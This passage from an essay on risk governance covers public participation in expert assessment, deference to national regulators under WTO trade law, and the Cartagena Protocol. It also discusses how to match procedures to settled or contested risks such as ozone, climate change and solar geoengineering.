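To judge who is vulnerable to a risk, assessors usually sort people by biology, into groups such as children, pregnant women and the genetically susceptible. Jasanoff points out that this leaves out history, place and social ties, which also affect how well someone withstands a harm. A fruit picker who lives alone in a caravan beside an orchard may be more vulnerable than a healthy neighbour of the same age and weight.

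Distribution concerns who benefits from a technology. In 1998 an American cotton-seed company patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed, so that farmers could not save any for the next year. Rumours spread that Monsanto would buy the company. An activist group named the technique the "Terminator", campaigned against it around the world and made Monsanto back down. The objection was that a company in one country could take away the rights of poor farmers in others, which regulators would have missed if they had asked only whether the crop was safe to eat. Jasanoff calls the campaign a popular technology assessment, carried out because official assessments had not done the job.

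Learning is about how people come to know things, especially after something has gone wrong. In 1984 gas from a US-designed chemical factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Those in charge learned the lessons that fitted what they already believed. The chemical industry improved its internal accounting and how it communicated risks, but developed no new way to assess what happens when a company moves a technology into a very different industrial culture.

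Jasanoff does not claim that public participation is enough. It may come too late, and greater openness sometimes leads the parties to pick apart each other's evidence instead of deliberating. Jasanoff describes the four headings as "pebbles thrown into a pond, with untested force". They are useful for finding what an assessment has missed, but they do not help decide between two groups who answer the questions differently.

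### The American report of 1996

The National Research Council, which had published the Red Book, had by then given regulators similar advice in *Understanding Risk* (1996). The report concentrated on risk characterisation, the last of the Red Book's four steps, which the committee thought officials had misunderstood. In its view, characterising a risk involves value-laden judgements and requires dialogue with affected citizens who may lack technical training "yet have essential information".

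The committee recommended what it called an analytic-deliberative process, in which scientific analysis and discussion repeatedly inform each other. Discussion begins when officials formulate the problem and continues as they choose which options and outcomes to consider, gather information and combine the results. *Understanding Risk* cited earlier advice that the public should help plan and define the scope of risk assessments for contaminated American nuclear weapons sites.

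All this costs time and money, and the committee suggested first diagnosing the decision and then choosing a process to match. The National Research Council admitted that nobody had carefully evaluated many of its examples and that there was no clear definition of success. In 1996, the proposal gave a good account of what could go wrong in a closed assessment but offered little proof that an open one did better.

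### Socially robust knowledge

The European officials who wanted to "democratise" expertise in 2001 hoped for "socially robust" results. Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons give the fullest account of the term in *Re-Thinking Science*, published the same year. They believe that a growing share of research is "Mode 2", their term for work on a practical problem by temporary teams from universities, companies, consultancies and campaign groups, who must satisfy many people besides their own colleagues. They describe their books as reflective essays, not empirical studies, and critics have questioned how new the trend is.

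Nowotny and colleagues define reliable knowledge as what specialists have validated by the standards of their own discipline. They argue that this is still necessary but no longer sufficient once other people use, challenge and depend on the results. In a 2003 article, which Peel quotes, Nowotny set out three aspects of socially robust knowledge: it is valid outside the laboratory as well as inside it, an extended group of experts is most likely to produce it, and it generally results from people repeatedly testing, expanding and modifying it.

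The Cumbrian caesium case illustrates the first aspect. The finding that clay binds caesium was reliable, and other soil scientists could reproduce it, but it led to wrong predictions when officials applied it to peat. Hill farmers in the extended group might have exposed the mistake in 1986, before the three weeks ran out. Repeated testing did eventually expose it, but only after years of failed predictions.

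Robustness is also different from acceptance. In *How Robust Is "Socially Robust Knowledge"?*, the German sociologist Weingart quotes the three authors' "fine but important distinction" between the two, in which they call robustness "prospective". A claim is accepted if people believe it now, and robust if it will hold up when conditions and critics change. Many British shoppers accepted in the early 1990s that beef was safe, but the claim collapsed in 1996. Conversely, growers may resist a finding that their favourite fungicide harms workers, yet find no error in the research after years of trying.

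This is why Nowotny and colleagues say that the term describes a process, which may in time reach "a certain stability". They also call robustness relational. A finding about spray drift may hold in dry Spanish orchards and fail in a windy Welsh valley, so nobody can call it robust once and for all. Someone has to ask which conditions and objections it has withstood.

Nowotny and colleagues also write that reliable knowledge can become socially robust only if society "perceives" the process that produced it as participative. This is a weak point in their account, because it makes robustness depend partly on what people believe about the process. A public relations campaign could make a finding more robust without anybody testing it further, and robustness of that kind is very close to the mere acceptance they wanted to distinguish it from.

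### A fungicide assessed in the open

Suppose a company applies to sell a new fungicide for apples. In a closed assessment, the ministry asks its toxicologists whether residues on the fruit are safe to eat and whether workers can spray the product safely if they follow the label. The company supplies the rat studies. The toxicologists set a limit of 6 milligrams a day for workers and calculate that a worker who wears a protective suit and stays out of a sprayed orchard for two days will absorb 3 milligrams a day. They report that exposure is half the limit, and the ministry approves the fungicide.

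An open assessment starts with a meeting about which questions to study. Orchard workers, growers, beekeepers, a consumer group and the company attend. The workers say that they take the suits off on hot days, and that at harvest the foreman sends them back in the next morning. They also think the fungicide gives them headaches. The beekeepers ask about mixtures, because growers usually spray the fungicide together with an insecticide. One grower wants the ministry to compare the fungicide with a disease-resistant apple variety. The ministry cannot afford to study everything, but it now has to choose in front of people who will ask for its reasons.

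The toxicologists test urine from 40 workers through a season. The average exposure is 4 milligrams a day, but it reaches 9 on the hottest days, which confirms what the workers said about the suits. Headaches are equally common on days with and without spraying, so the workers were wrong about them.

The season's average is below the limit, but the worst days are above it. Funtowicz and Ravetz warn that an average good enough for general regulation can conceal damaging peaks. Toxicologists may be able to say whether one bad day does harm or only the total matters. If they don't know, someone writing up the results has to decide which figure to put first, and the workers and the company will want different ones. An open report gives both figures and explains the disagreement.

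Ministers then decide, as they would have anyway. They might refuse approval, insist on a longer wait before workers return, or accept the exposure because the alternative is worse. Three years later the toxicologists repeat the tests, because growers may have changed their habits or a hot summer may have raised the risk.

I made up this example, so it favours open assessment, and real workers might have had nothing useful to add. It still shows that the benefit would come from participants changing the questions and conditions of the study, while ordinary toxicology produced the answers. If the workers had voted on whether the fungicide caused headaches, the report would have been wrong.

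### Does the idea solve anything?

Weingart concluded that *Re-Thinking Science* does not define socially robust knowledge. The book leaves open whether the term describes something that exists or something that ought to exist. Weingart thinks the term is popular because its vagueness lets people believe they have solved a problem that a more concrete term would show to be unsolved.

The vagueness also causes practical problems. Saying that a process "may reach a certain stability" gives no criterion for deciding when it has. A ministry that must license the fungicide by March needs to know whether one round of testing and comment is enough. Without an agreed stopping point, the company can call the result robust after the first round, campaigners can demand a fourth, and whoever gains from delay has an advantage.

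Weingart also charges that the term only restates an old dilemma. Elected governments draw their authority from votes, while experts draw theirs from certified knowledge. Giving the public more control over expert judgements costs those judgements some of the reliability that makes them useful, and giving experts more control over decisions takes power from voters. In Weingart's reading, Nowotny and colleagues promise that science will keep its "epistemological core", the values and methods that make it reliable, and then avoid the dilemma by declaring that core "empty". They have since said, less starkly, that the core is more usually crowded with competing ideas of knowledge.

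The dilemma is real, but it is not equally serious at every stage. Workers who get a question about July added to the assessment do not make the urine tests less reliable. The danger comes when outsiders influence how toxicologists interpret the results. Weingart would allow the public some influence over which research governments fund and how they use new knowledge, but objects to public control over the production of knowledge. Most of what happened in the fungicide example could be defended against that objection, unlike many of the more ambitious claims about transforming science.

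Jasanoff has suggested another way out, which is to treat experts as delegates who exercise judgement on the public's behalf and must account for it. Citizens would accept that experts are there to serve the common good, and would stop expecting unquestionable science from them. Weingart finds the same dilemma in this proposal. Delegation does at least give a reason for openness that doesn't require citizens to know toxicology, just as a client can dismiss a lawyer without having studied law.

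### Rights and expertise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans made a different criticism in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They agreed with their colleagues that scientific training is not the only source of relevant knowledge, but objected that sociologists had explained why participation should widen without saying where it should stop. They called this the "problem of extension".

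Collins and Evans argue that everyone has a political right to help decide whether a society should accept a technology, but that this right does not give anyone knowledge of a technical subject such as caesium. On technical questions, they would widen participation only to people with relevant experience, with or without a degree. They distinguish "contributory expertise", which is enough to add something to a field, from "interactional expertise", which is enough to hold a proper conversation with its specialists.

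The Cumbrian farmers are one of their main examples. In their view, the farmers were uncertified experts on hill sheep rather than laypeople, and the government's scientists lacked the interactional expertise to learn from them. The case therefore supports inviting the farmers, but not a random sample of people from Carlisle. Lyme disease and the orchard workers' suits fit this reading equally well, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses such cases to argue that the general public should take part in technical assessment.

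Jasanoff and Wynne both replied to Collins and Evans in 2003. Jasanoff argued that democracies open expert bodies to the public partly to gain knowledge, but also so that citizens can see how experts use their power, hold them to account and challenge how they frame problems. She also argued that officials cannot simply look up which expertise is relevant, because institutions decide what counts as relevant and do so differently in different countries. Wynne objected that Collins and Evans take the question as given. They ask who is competent to say whether a GM crop is safe, but many people object to treating safety as the only question.

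These replies about framing are good, but Collins and Evans can accept them because their argument doesn't require scientists to choose the question. They could treat framing as political and open to everyone, and keep their restriction for the technical work that follows. That works only if someone can tell where the technical work begins, and the choice between the average and the worst day in the orchard is partly political and partly technical. The two sides therefore end up arguing about the boundary between science and politics, as supporters of separation and their critics do.

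Collins and Evans have the stronger argument on claims by outsiders that scientists can test, such as the headaches. Neither Jasanoff's four questions nor the extended peer community includes a rule for dropping a claim that has failed. But their approach requires somebody to decide whose experience is relevant, and in 1986 that would have been the same officials who paid too little attention to the farmers.

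Public participation gets harder when the people affected live in several countries, because they may disagree about what participation requires. In *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy*, Jasanoff compares two disputes over translation from around 1990. A Californian county refused to give the largely Spanish-speaking residents of Kettleman City a translation of a 1,000-page report on a planned waste incinerator, and a court ruled that this had prevented meaningful participation. At a hearing in Cologne on releasing GM organisms, citizens asked for scientific papers in German, and officials saw the request as a delaying tactic. Germany abolished the hearings in 1993.

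An international body would have to choose between such ideas of participation before inviting anyone. It would also have to decide who is affected. When a country assesses the fungicide on apples it imports, its toxicologists look at the residues its own consumers will eat. The pickers who took their suits off live in the exporting country, so the importer's framing of the risk excludes their exposure. None of the writers discussed here explains who could require the importer to ask about it.

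## The case for leaving risk decisions to each country

An international body would need some authority over how countries judge risks to make an importing country take foreign fruit pickers into account. Supporters of national decision-making would give it little or none. They argue that a government knows what its people fear and will tolerate, and answers to them if it gets a decision wrong, while three WTO panellists in Geneva lack that knowledge and accountability. They conclude that international bodies should show deference, which means accepting a national authority's judgement instead of substituting their own.

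The "standard of review" determines how far international adjudicators should defer to a country's findings of fact and legal conclusions (Zleptnig 2002). Most proposals for setting it concern the WTO. Some writers want WTO panels to accept a country's science and its attitude to risk outright. Catherine Button would have panels ask whether the regulator acted reasonably, and a third group would have them examine only how the country reached its decision.

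### Full deference

The American lawyer David Wirth argued early for deference. In *The Role of Science in the Uruguay Round and NAFTA Trade Disciplines* (1994), he wrote that trade bodies should review national health rules only within clearly defined limits. Peel quotes his reason, that science can inform a regulation but cannot settle exactly what the regulation should require.

*Food Fears* (Guzman 2005) works the argument out in more detail by weighing the benefits of reviewing trade restrictions against the drawbacks. It does not appeal to sovereignty, because governments give up some sovereignty in every treaty and the appeal would count against all of them. A ban on imported beef does the same damage to trade whether a minister defends it as a health measure or as temporary relief for farmers, so removing it brings the same benefit in either case, but reviewing it as a health measure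 has greater drawbacks.

One reason is that panels are more likely to misjudge a dispute about risk than one about whether cheap imports are hurting an industry. Economists broadly agree on how to tell whether imports are doing harm, but populations differ in how much risk they accept and how far they trust the evidence. A panel has to guess at those attitudes while both sides have an incentive to misrepresent them. Its members usually have no scientific training, no money for research and about six months. They can appoint experts, but if the experts disagree, the panel has to choose between them.

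The mistakes are also more expensive, because a government that thinks a food is dangerous may refuse to let it in even if a panel rules against it. The European Community lost a WTO case in 1998 over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and kept the ban. The WTO then allowed the United States to impose trade sanctions worth up to $117 million a year, which added a second trade barrier to the one the ruling was supposed to remove.

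Guzman would therefore have panels accept a country's acceptable level of risk, its reading of the evidence, and its view of how its rule relates to its risk assessment. Panels would still enforce the treaty's requirements on openness, discrimination and less restrictive alternatives. If a country banned apples carrying a certain fungicide, an exporter could complain that the country allowed the same fungicide on its own apples, but not that the science was weak.

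Guzman admits that questions about discrimination can require panels to assess the science again. In a dispute over Australia's restrictions on Canadian salmon, the panel had to decide whether imports of herring and other fish posed comparable disease risks. Guzman thinks this is tolerable because the losing country can comply without giving up its protection. Australia modified its salmon rules and also restricted the other fish. That outcome let Australia remain cautious, but it is odd for a trade treaty, since herring exporters faced new restrictions though they had no part in the dispute.

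Guzman also sees value in countries having different rules. A poor country where people go hungry might sensibly accept cheap meat from hormone-treated cattle that a rich country would refuse, and a common rule would hurt one of them. Prévost adds that governments would support trade rules more readily if the rules respected their different health priorities. In an earlier paper, *Risk Regulation Under the WTO SPS Agreement*, Peel found it ironic that trade law relies on science to settle value-laden questions, when science's claim to authority rests on being free of values.

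The argument from accountability does not apply to the many governments that do not answer to voters. Guzman notes that some WTO members are not democracies but sets the matter aside. For those countries, the case for deference has to rest on the panels' weaknesses and the harm done by rulings that nobody obeys.

### A reasonable regulator

In *The Power to Protect* (2004), Button would have WTO panels keep some review of the science. Panels would ask whether a reasonable regulator could have adopted the same measure, an idea Button bases on a WTO dispute about asbestos. They would check that the measure had a scientific justification, but would not reweigh each study or object to how the regulator combined the studies with social and cultural concerns. Button thought this would ease the tension over national health rules better than having the WTO adopt the precautionary principle, the idea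 that governments need not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against serious harm.

Suppose eight competent studies find a fungicide harmless and two find that it damages nerves. Under this test, a ministry could probably ban the fungicide if it could explain why it took the two studies seriously, but a rumour would not be enough. Under Guzman's proposal, the panel would not ask about the studies.

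Peel objects that Button does not explain how a panel would recognise a reasonable use of science, and that WTO law offers little guidance. Button concedes that the trading system's aims are unclear. Guzman goes further and argues that a panel must either accept a country's view of the evidence or form its own, with no middle ground. That seems too strong, because dismissing a rumour takes some judgement, but much less than choosing between ten studies.

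### Procedural review

Other lawyers would have the panel examine how a country made its decision rather than the decision itself. In *Democracy, science and free trade* (2000), Howse disagrees that the SPS Agreement robs voters of their choices. Howse argues that democracy involves more than acting on popular alarm. Citizens and their representatives deliberate better when they have accurate information about a risk and the cost of each way of controlling it, so a duty to assess risks can strengthen democracy. But if they know the facts and have explicitly considered the effect on everyone legitimately concerned, Howse argues, their choice deserves respect even when scientists would have chosen differently.

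Some trade economists reply that international rules should limit what governments can do, because well-organised industries often capture regulators, which leads to policies most citizens don't want. Howse doubts the evidence for this. He also points out that people value governing themselves and might resent being rescued from their own flawed institutions.

Peel groups Howse with Jan Bohanes and Oren Perez, two other lawyers who favour procedural review, which means checking how a country reached its risk decision and leaving aside whether its scientific conclusion was right. Peel draws three criteria from their work:

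- Did the authority consider all the relevant scientific, economic and public views?
- Did it explain the reasons for its decision?
- Did other scientists review the evidence, and could people criticise it openly?

A ministry that banned the fungicide without hearing from growers would fail the first test, but it could then hear from them, explain why it was unpersuaded and keep the ban. If it lost on the science instead, it would need new evidence to keep the ban.

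### The Cartagena Protocol

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2000) already leaves decisions of this kind to each country. Governments adopted the treaty in Montreal, and it came into force in September 2003. It covers "living modified organisms", which are living things, such as seeds, with a new combination of genes produced by modern biotechnology.

Before modified seed first crosses a border for planting, the exporting country must notify the importing country or require the exporter to do so. The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice. Within 270 days of receiving it, the country must approve the import, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. It must give reasons unless it approves the import unconditionally, and a failure to reply never counts as consent. Crops meant for eating or processing go through a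 lighter procedure. A country that approves such a crop for its own market must inform the others within 15 days, and each of them can then decide under its own law.

Article 15 requires a scientifically sound risk assessment for decisions about planting. The importing country must ensure this is done, but may require the exporter to carry out the assessment and pay for it. This helps poor countries with few toxicologists or ecologists, though it may also leave them relying on studies by the company that wants to sell the seed.

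The Protocol gives importing countries more freedom to take precautions than the SPS Agreement does. Under Article 10, a country may refuse an organism even if too little scientific knowledge exists to establish how much harm it could do. Such a refusal has no expiry date, whereas one under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement is only provisional. The exporter can ask for a review if circumstances change or new information appears, and the importing country must reply with reasons within 90 days.

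Article 23 requires governments to consult the public about modified organisms and to publish the results of their decisions. But they do so "in accordance with their respective laws and regulations", so a country whose laws provide for very little consultation may not have to offer much more.

Article 26 lets a government take social and economic effects into account if they arise from the organism's impact on biological diversity, especially where that diversity matters to indigenous and local communities. A government could presumably refuse a modified maize that might cross with the traditional varieties a village depends on. It would have more trouble using the article to refuse the maize on the grounds that large farms would drive out small ones, since that harm need not involve biodiversity. Developing countries had pressed for such considerations during the negotiations. Most developed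 countries thought they had little relevance, according to *Socio-Economic Considerations under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, which calls the article a broad compromise.

Other treaties also limit this freedom. Countries may take stricter measures, or weigh social and economic effects, only if this is consistent with their other international obligations, which for most of them include the SPS Agreement. The preamble states that the Protocol does not change rights and duties under existing treaties, but also that this does not make the Protocol subordinate to them, which leaves unclear which treaty prevails in a conflict. The United States, Canada and Argentina had not joined the Protocol when they challenged European restrictions on GM products at the WTO in 2003.

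### Fear as a cover for protection

Deference makes it easier for a government to shield its farmers under a respectable pretext. Peel points out that governments can most easily exploit science when it is a poor guide to a risk, whether to block imports or to avoid regulating at all. Public opinion is not an independent check either. If officials treat two similar products differently, shoppers may conclude that one is dangerous, and the officials can then cite that fear to justify the rule.

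Guzman relies on publicity to prevent this. A ministry that must publish its rules and answer questions about its risk assessment will find a flimsy excuse embarrassing, and other governments and its own citizens will complain more loudly the flimsier the excuse is. As evidence, Guzman cites the trade rules' exception for national security, which governments then rarely invoked even though most lawyers thought no panel could review its use. This comparison has been less convincing since 2018, when the United States cited national security to justify tariffs on steel and aluminium, including imports from close allies, and went ahead despite those allies' complaints.

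Exporting governments have interests too. As Guzman observes, if the United States sells hormone-treated beef abroad, American producers earn the profits while any illness falls partly on foreigners. American officials may therefore understate a risk for much the same reason that European officials might exaggerate it. Guzman accepts that an impartial tribunal would be the best judge if all populations felt the same way about risk. The case for deference therefore depends on how many disputes come from real differences in public attitudes to risk and how many from lobbying. Guzman admits that it is difficult to say where the balance lies without empirical evidence on the costs.

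### Judging a procedure

Peel argues that panels would still have to make value judgements about risk to decide what counts as an "adequate" process, even though procedural review was meant to spare them from doing so. A panel that faults a ministry for ignoring beekeepers has decided that harm to bees belongs in the assessment, which is a choice about framing. Howse makes the same objection to tests of minimum scientific evidence, and it applies about as well to his own approach. Peel adds that American courts review regulators in a similar way, and that experience there does not clearly show that procedural review is better than reviewing the substance.

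The best reply is that a mistake about procedure does less harm. If the panel is wrong about the beekeepers, the ministry loses some months on another hearing and can then do what it intended. But a protectionist ministry with enough lawyers can also hold hearings, publish 400 pages of reasons, and impose the ban it wanted from the start.

Foreign producers may also be unable to use the rights a procedure gives them. A large chemical company can follow and comment on every proposed food rule in every market, but an association of bean growers in a poor country probably cannot, and may first hear of a new limit when a buyer cancels an order.

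### People outside the deciding country

Harm to foreign growers is the hardest problem for anyone who bases the case for national decisions on democracy. Suppose a rich country lowers its pesticide residue limit for green beans, which prevents one illness every ten years and puts 2,000 growers abroad out of business. Unlike the shoppers who gain, these growers cannot vote in that country. Under full deference to national decisions, the government may ignore the foreign growers as long as its own few bean growers face the same limit and no milder rule would give the same protection.

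Scott (2004), in *European Regulation of GMOs*, responds that international review can strengthen democracy by making governments answer to people outside the country whom their decisions affect. Scott takes this idea of "external accountability" from the political scientist Robert Keohane. One of Scott's examples is a dispute over American restrictions on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles well enough. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body objected, among other things, that the United States had given exporting countries no formal chance to be heard before refusing them, though it did not object to protecting turtles.

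This is a good argument against full deference and a reason to prefer procedural review, under which a government must listen to outsiders but still makes the decision. Procedural review would give the bean growers only limited help, however, because the ministry could hear them and then lower the limit anyway.

Scott concedes that if a panel applies a stronger test, such as whether a rule is rational or proportionate, it must decide how far a government may regulate in response to public opinion, and Scott sees no easy answer. Skogstad (2011) describes European officials facing conflicting demands over GM crops from their own citizens and fellow WTO members. Some writers would make the deference given to such officials depend on the state of the science.

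In all these disputes, each country can at least follow its own judgement within its borders. Europeans can refuse hormone-treated beef while Americans eat it. This is impossible when the hazard itself crosses the border, as fallout and pollen do and as a harmful AI system might. If one country thinks a reactor is safe and its neighbour does not, deferring to national authorities does not settle which authority should prevail.

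The Convention on Biological Diversity's protocol deals with part of this problem. Each country must take measures to prevent modified organisms from spreading abroad by accident. If a release is likely to cause significant harm in other countries, the government must notify them as soon as it knows and consult them immediately. But it does not need their consent before it allows planting, so a country that can refuse imports of modified seed has no veto over a neighbour planting the same seed near their shared border.

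## The case for matching the procedure to the kind of risk

Neighbours who disagree about a reactor may still agree about how to test cattle for BSE, or how much lead to allow in drinking water. Supporters of the fourth position think no single division of labour suits all these risks. Where the science is firm and people agree on what to protect, they would leave most of the work to scientists and international bodies. Where neither is true, they would give national governments and the public a larger role.

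### The certainty-consensus continuum

Winickoff, Jasanoff, Wynne and two colleagues (2005) give the fullest version of this idea for trade law in *Adjudicating the GM Food Wars*, which they wrote with a WTO dispute over GM crops in mind. They place risks on a certainty-consensus continuum, which runs from low certainty and low consensus to high certainty and high consensus. Certainty concerns the quality of the knowledge and of the methods for analysing it. Consensus concerns whether people agree on how to frame the scientific questions and on which values policy should protect. Other writers had already ranked risks by how uncertain the science was, and Winickoff and colleagues added agreement on values and methods.

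Smoking is their example of a settled risk. Studies in many countries have reached similar conclusions about cancer and heart disease, and scientists have accepted ways of studying the effects in living people. GM crops are their example at the other end of the scale, where assessors may have only a few animal studies and have to choose how to extrapolate from them, and where people disagree about what the harm would be.

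A WTO panel would need a way to place a risk on this scale. Winickoff and colleagues suggest starting with the technology's age, since scientists may not have standard methods for assessing a new one, and the public has had little time to see what it does in ordinary use. The panel would also check whether Codex or a similar body had agreed on a standard or a method of assessment. Either government could then challenge the resulting presumption by pointing to unsolved problems in measuring the harm. Finally, the panel would ask whether people agree on the nature, sources and extent of the risk, for instance whether it is a matter of health, the environment or both. Evidence could come from regulators' reports, public dialogues, polls, referendums and what consumers buy.

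The risks of a fungicide with thirty years of use and a Codex limit would probably be classed as largely settled. Those of a new spray that silences a gene in the fungus would at first be classed as largely unsettled, even if the spray later proved harmless.

The classification would affect whether a country could restrict a product provisionally under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement. At the low and middle parts of the scale, the country could do so, but it would have to submit a plan of studies with expected completion dates, and the panel would keep the case open to check that the studies were being carried out. For a settled risk, the panel would presume that the country could not use Article 5.7.

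Winickoff and colleagues conclude that risks tend to move along the scale. Scientists established the dangers of second-hand smoke long after those of smoking itself, and international agreement on the human causes of climate change took about twenty years. A new technology will therefore usually start as a contested risk but may not remain one.

The other corollary is that public input matters most when the risk is highly uncertain. Officials then have more discretion, so their choices need more democratic support, and outsiders can help them ask the right questions. Winickoff and colleagues give the example of StarLink, a GM maize that American regulators approved in 1998 for animals but not for people, because it might cause allergies. In September 2000 its DNA turned up in processed food, forcing the industry into a huge recall. The regulators had not foreseen how farmers and grain merchants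 would handle the crop. Winickoff and colleagues suggest that a more inclusive assessment might have prevented this. That is plausible, but the people most likely to have spotted the problem were grain merchants, who have relevant experience, rather than the general public.

Their example of a GM grass is better evidence. After public comments in March 2004, American government scientists studied how far the grass's pollen travelled and found that it had pollinated test plants 13 miles downwind. The regulators then ordered a full environmental assessment.

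### Why settled risks are easier

An international body that deals with a settled risk can involve fewer people. Peel argues that governments, companies and campaigners are already likely to find the science credible, so they have less need to help produce it. Winickoff and colleagues add that a settled risk leaves fewer rational policies to choose from. A tribunal can therefore be stricter with a country that departs from them, and can expect it to do more to show that it isn't protecting its farmers.

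Suppose thirty studies in ten countries find that more than 6 milligrams a day of a fungicide damages nerves, and every government wants to prevent this. Daily limits of 5 and 3 milligrams are both reasonable, but a limit of 0.01 milligrams would be hard to justify. For the gene-silencing spray, there might be only two studies, with conflicting results, while people argue over whether the real problem is residues, bees or the company's patent. A government could then reasonably defend a ban, a warning label or unrestricted sale.

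The fungicide example depends heavily on agreement about values. In the earlier contaminant example, countries used the same estimate of deaths but set limits that differed by a factor of 10,000, so better science alone would not have brought the limits closer together.

### Starting locally

For contested risks, Peel advises governments to begin with local or regional decisions, and perhaps move to a global one later if the uncertainty decreases and people come to frame the risk in similar ways. Peel admits this is a modest ambition for a globalised world. But legitimacy and trust are scarcer than expertise above the national level, and Peel thinks global decisions based on science should not go further than legitimacy and trust can support.

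This is sensible advice for most food. Countries can learn from one another's experience, and a mistake does less damage if only one region makes it. Exporters bear much of the cost because they must meet several sets of rules, which is hardest for small producers in poor countries. Views also may not converge. Regional rules create companies and officials with an interest in keeping them, so the rules may outlast the doubts that led to them.

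The advice is no help with hazards that cross borders by themselves, since no region can choose its own ozone layer.

### Renn's four kinds of risk

The German sociologist Ortwin Renn uses a different scheme, developed with the International Risk Governance Council, a Swiss foundation. He classes risks as simple, complex, uncertain or ambiguous, and brings more people into the discussion at each step.

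Simple risks have well-understood causes and probabilities, and provoke little controversy. Agency staff can handle them with statistics and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Complex risks, such as those of many toxic substances, have many interacting causes, so experts from several fields need to compare their models. A risk is uncertain if its probability or the damage remains in serious doubt. Renn would then bring in the people who might suffer and those who would benefit to discuss how much extra safety is worth paying for.

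A risk is ambiguous if people draw different conclusions from the same findings or disagree about values. Renn gives the example of an experiment in which electromagnetic radiation increases activity in the brain. Scientists may agree on the measurement but not on whether it shows harm or only a normal bodily response. For risks like this, Renn would invite the wider public to take part and begin by asking whether the issue is about risk at all. Parents who object to "designer babies", for example, may be worried about more than the chance that the procedure will go wrong.

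Most risks combine more than one of the four types. Renn describes nuclear power as complex and ambiguous but only slightly uncertain, and passive smoking as fairly simple and certain but highly ambiguous. Winickoff and colleagues instead see second-hand smoke as a risk on its way to being settled. Renn's description seems better, because scientists can finish measuring the harm while people are still arguing about whether a bar owner may let customers smoke. *Conceptualizing social risk in relation to climate change and assisted ecosystem adaptation* applies the four types to schemes for helping ecosystems adapt, and notes that some kinds of uncertainty are easier to resolve than others.

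Renn's scheme is more useful to an official deciding whom to invite to a meeting than to an international tribunal deciding how far to defer to a government that has already held one.

### Splitting the scale in two

The continuum also has no obvious place for passive smoking, because it runs from low on both measures to high on both, and passive smoking is high on one and low on the other. Some of the most important international risks are of this kind, so it helps to separate the two measures.

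| | Governments broadly agree on what to protect and how | Governments disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm science** | Smoking, as a risk to the smoker | Climate change |
| **Incomplete science** | Ozone in 1987 | Solar geoengineering |

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, committing to halve their use of CFCs, the gases that threatened the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. Molina and Rowland had proposed thirteen years earlier that CFCs could destroy ozone, but scientists had not yet confirmed that this explained the hole over Antarctica. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected changes in air circulation or in the sun's activity. Research aircraft were still flying into the hole from southern Chile when the diplomats met in Montreal. The aircraft's measurements soon pointed strongly to chlorine, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main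 CFCs.

Ozone belongs nearer the middle of its column than the bottom because there was plenty of science in 1987, though it was incomplete. Governments could act before they were sure because they had arranged for experts to review the evidence at least every four years and had agreed on a way to tighten the limits.

The history also gives Peel's advice some support. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, before there was a global agreement. Those restrictions showed that people could manage without CFCs in products such as deodorant, though they did little to settle questions about the chemistry.

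Climate change is the opposite case. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expected scientists to need at least another decade to detect the human effect on the climate unequivocally. By 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set common binding targets for rich countries, but under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country sets its own. National discretion grew as scientific certainty rose, which is hard to explain with a single scale on which the two measures rise together.

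In November 2026 the UN climate conference in Antalya, COP31, ended without agreement on its main political statement. The latest draft acknowledged that warming would probably exceed 1.5°C, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Governments argued instead about whether to mention the move away from fossil fuels, and about carbon capture, which opponents thought countries would use to justify producing more oil and gas. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that many developing countries also complained about the lack of progress on finance, including on a proposed $120 billion target to help them adapt.

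Observers disagreed about whom to blame. Carbon Brief reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text, which lacked clear language on curbing fossil fuels. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) accuse the European Union of wrecking a deal that many developing countries would have accepted despite its poor terms on finance. A better estimate of warming would not settle a dispute about who should give up what.

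Politicians still dispute the science, and President Trump has called climate change a "con job". But when the UN General Assembly voted in May 2026 to endorse a court opinion on countries' climate duties, the State Department's stated worry was the threat to American industry, according to Ada Derana's *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* (2026). The resolution passed by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia, all large oil producers, voted against it with the United States.

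### When governments cannot agree on who should assess

Solar geoengineering, or solar radiation modification, means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. In February 2024 the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi discussed a Swiss proposal for an expert group on the subject. The group would have reported on possible uses, risks and ethical considerations, but had no power to approve anything. The sponsors withdrew the proposal on 29 February. Ross reported in *Safety fears stall U.N. bid to examine sun-blocking climate change tech* that opponents worried about harm to health and the environment, and about giving big polluters an excuse.

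In *A solar geoengineering Trojan horse at UNEA-6* (2024), the campaigners at the ETC Group explained that they objected to the expert group because they feared supporters of geoengineering would use it to become the main authority in global discussions. People who worry about a technology's dangers would normally want experts to examine them, but appointing assessors can make the technology look like a normal policy option, and it gives someone control over how the issue is framed.

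According to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), an international group of legal, social and natural scientists went further in November, arguing that governments should commit to not developing solar geoengineering at all. They reject the idea that the dispute is fundamentally about a gap in knowledge, and deny that helping to govern the research can replace the power to decide. They were responding partly to a UN Environment Programme working paper from May, which found that solar geoengineering was not currently a viable response to climate change but described continued research under global oversight as prudent.

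Their argument challenges the idea that risks move towards the settled end over time. They say no small test can show how the whole climate would respond, so only full deployment would provide the evidence, and by then people would already be living with the consequences. If they are right, this risk may stay uncertain until full deployment.

They probably overstate how little scientists can learn. Climate models and volcanic eruptions provide some evidence. Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two after it erupted in 1991. But one eruption is a poor guide to decades of deliberate spraying, especially to its effects on rainfall in particular countries, which many governments would most like to know about.

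Local experimentation does not help much either. A country cannot cool only its own territory, so if it acts alone, it in effect decides for everyone else.

### Values, cost and substitutes

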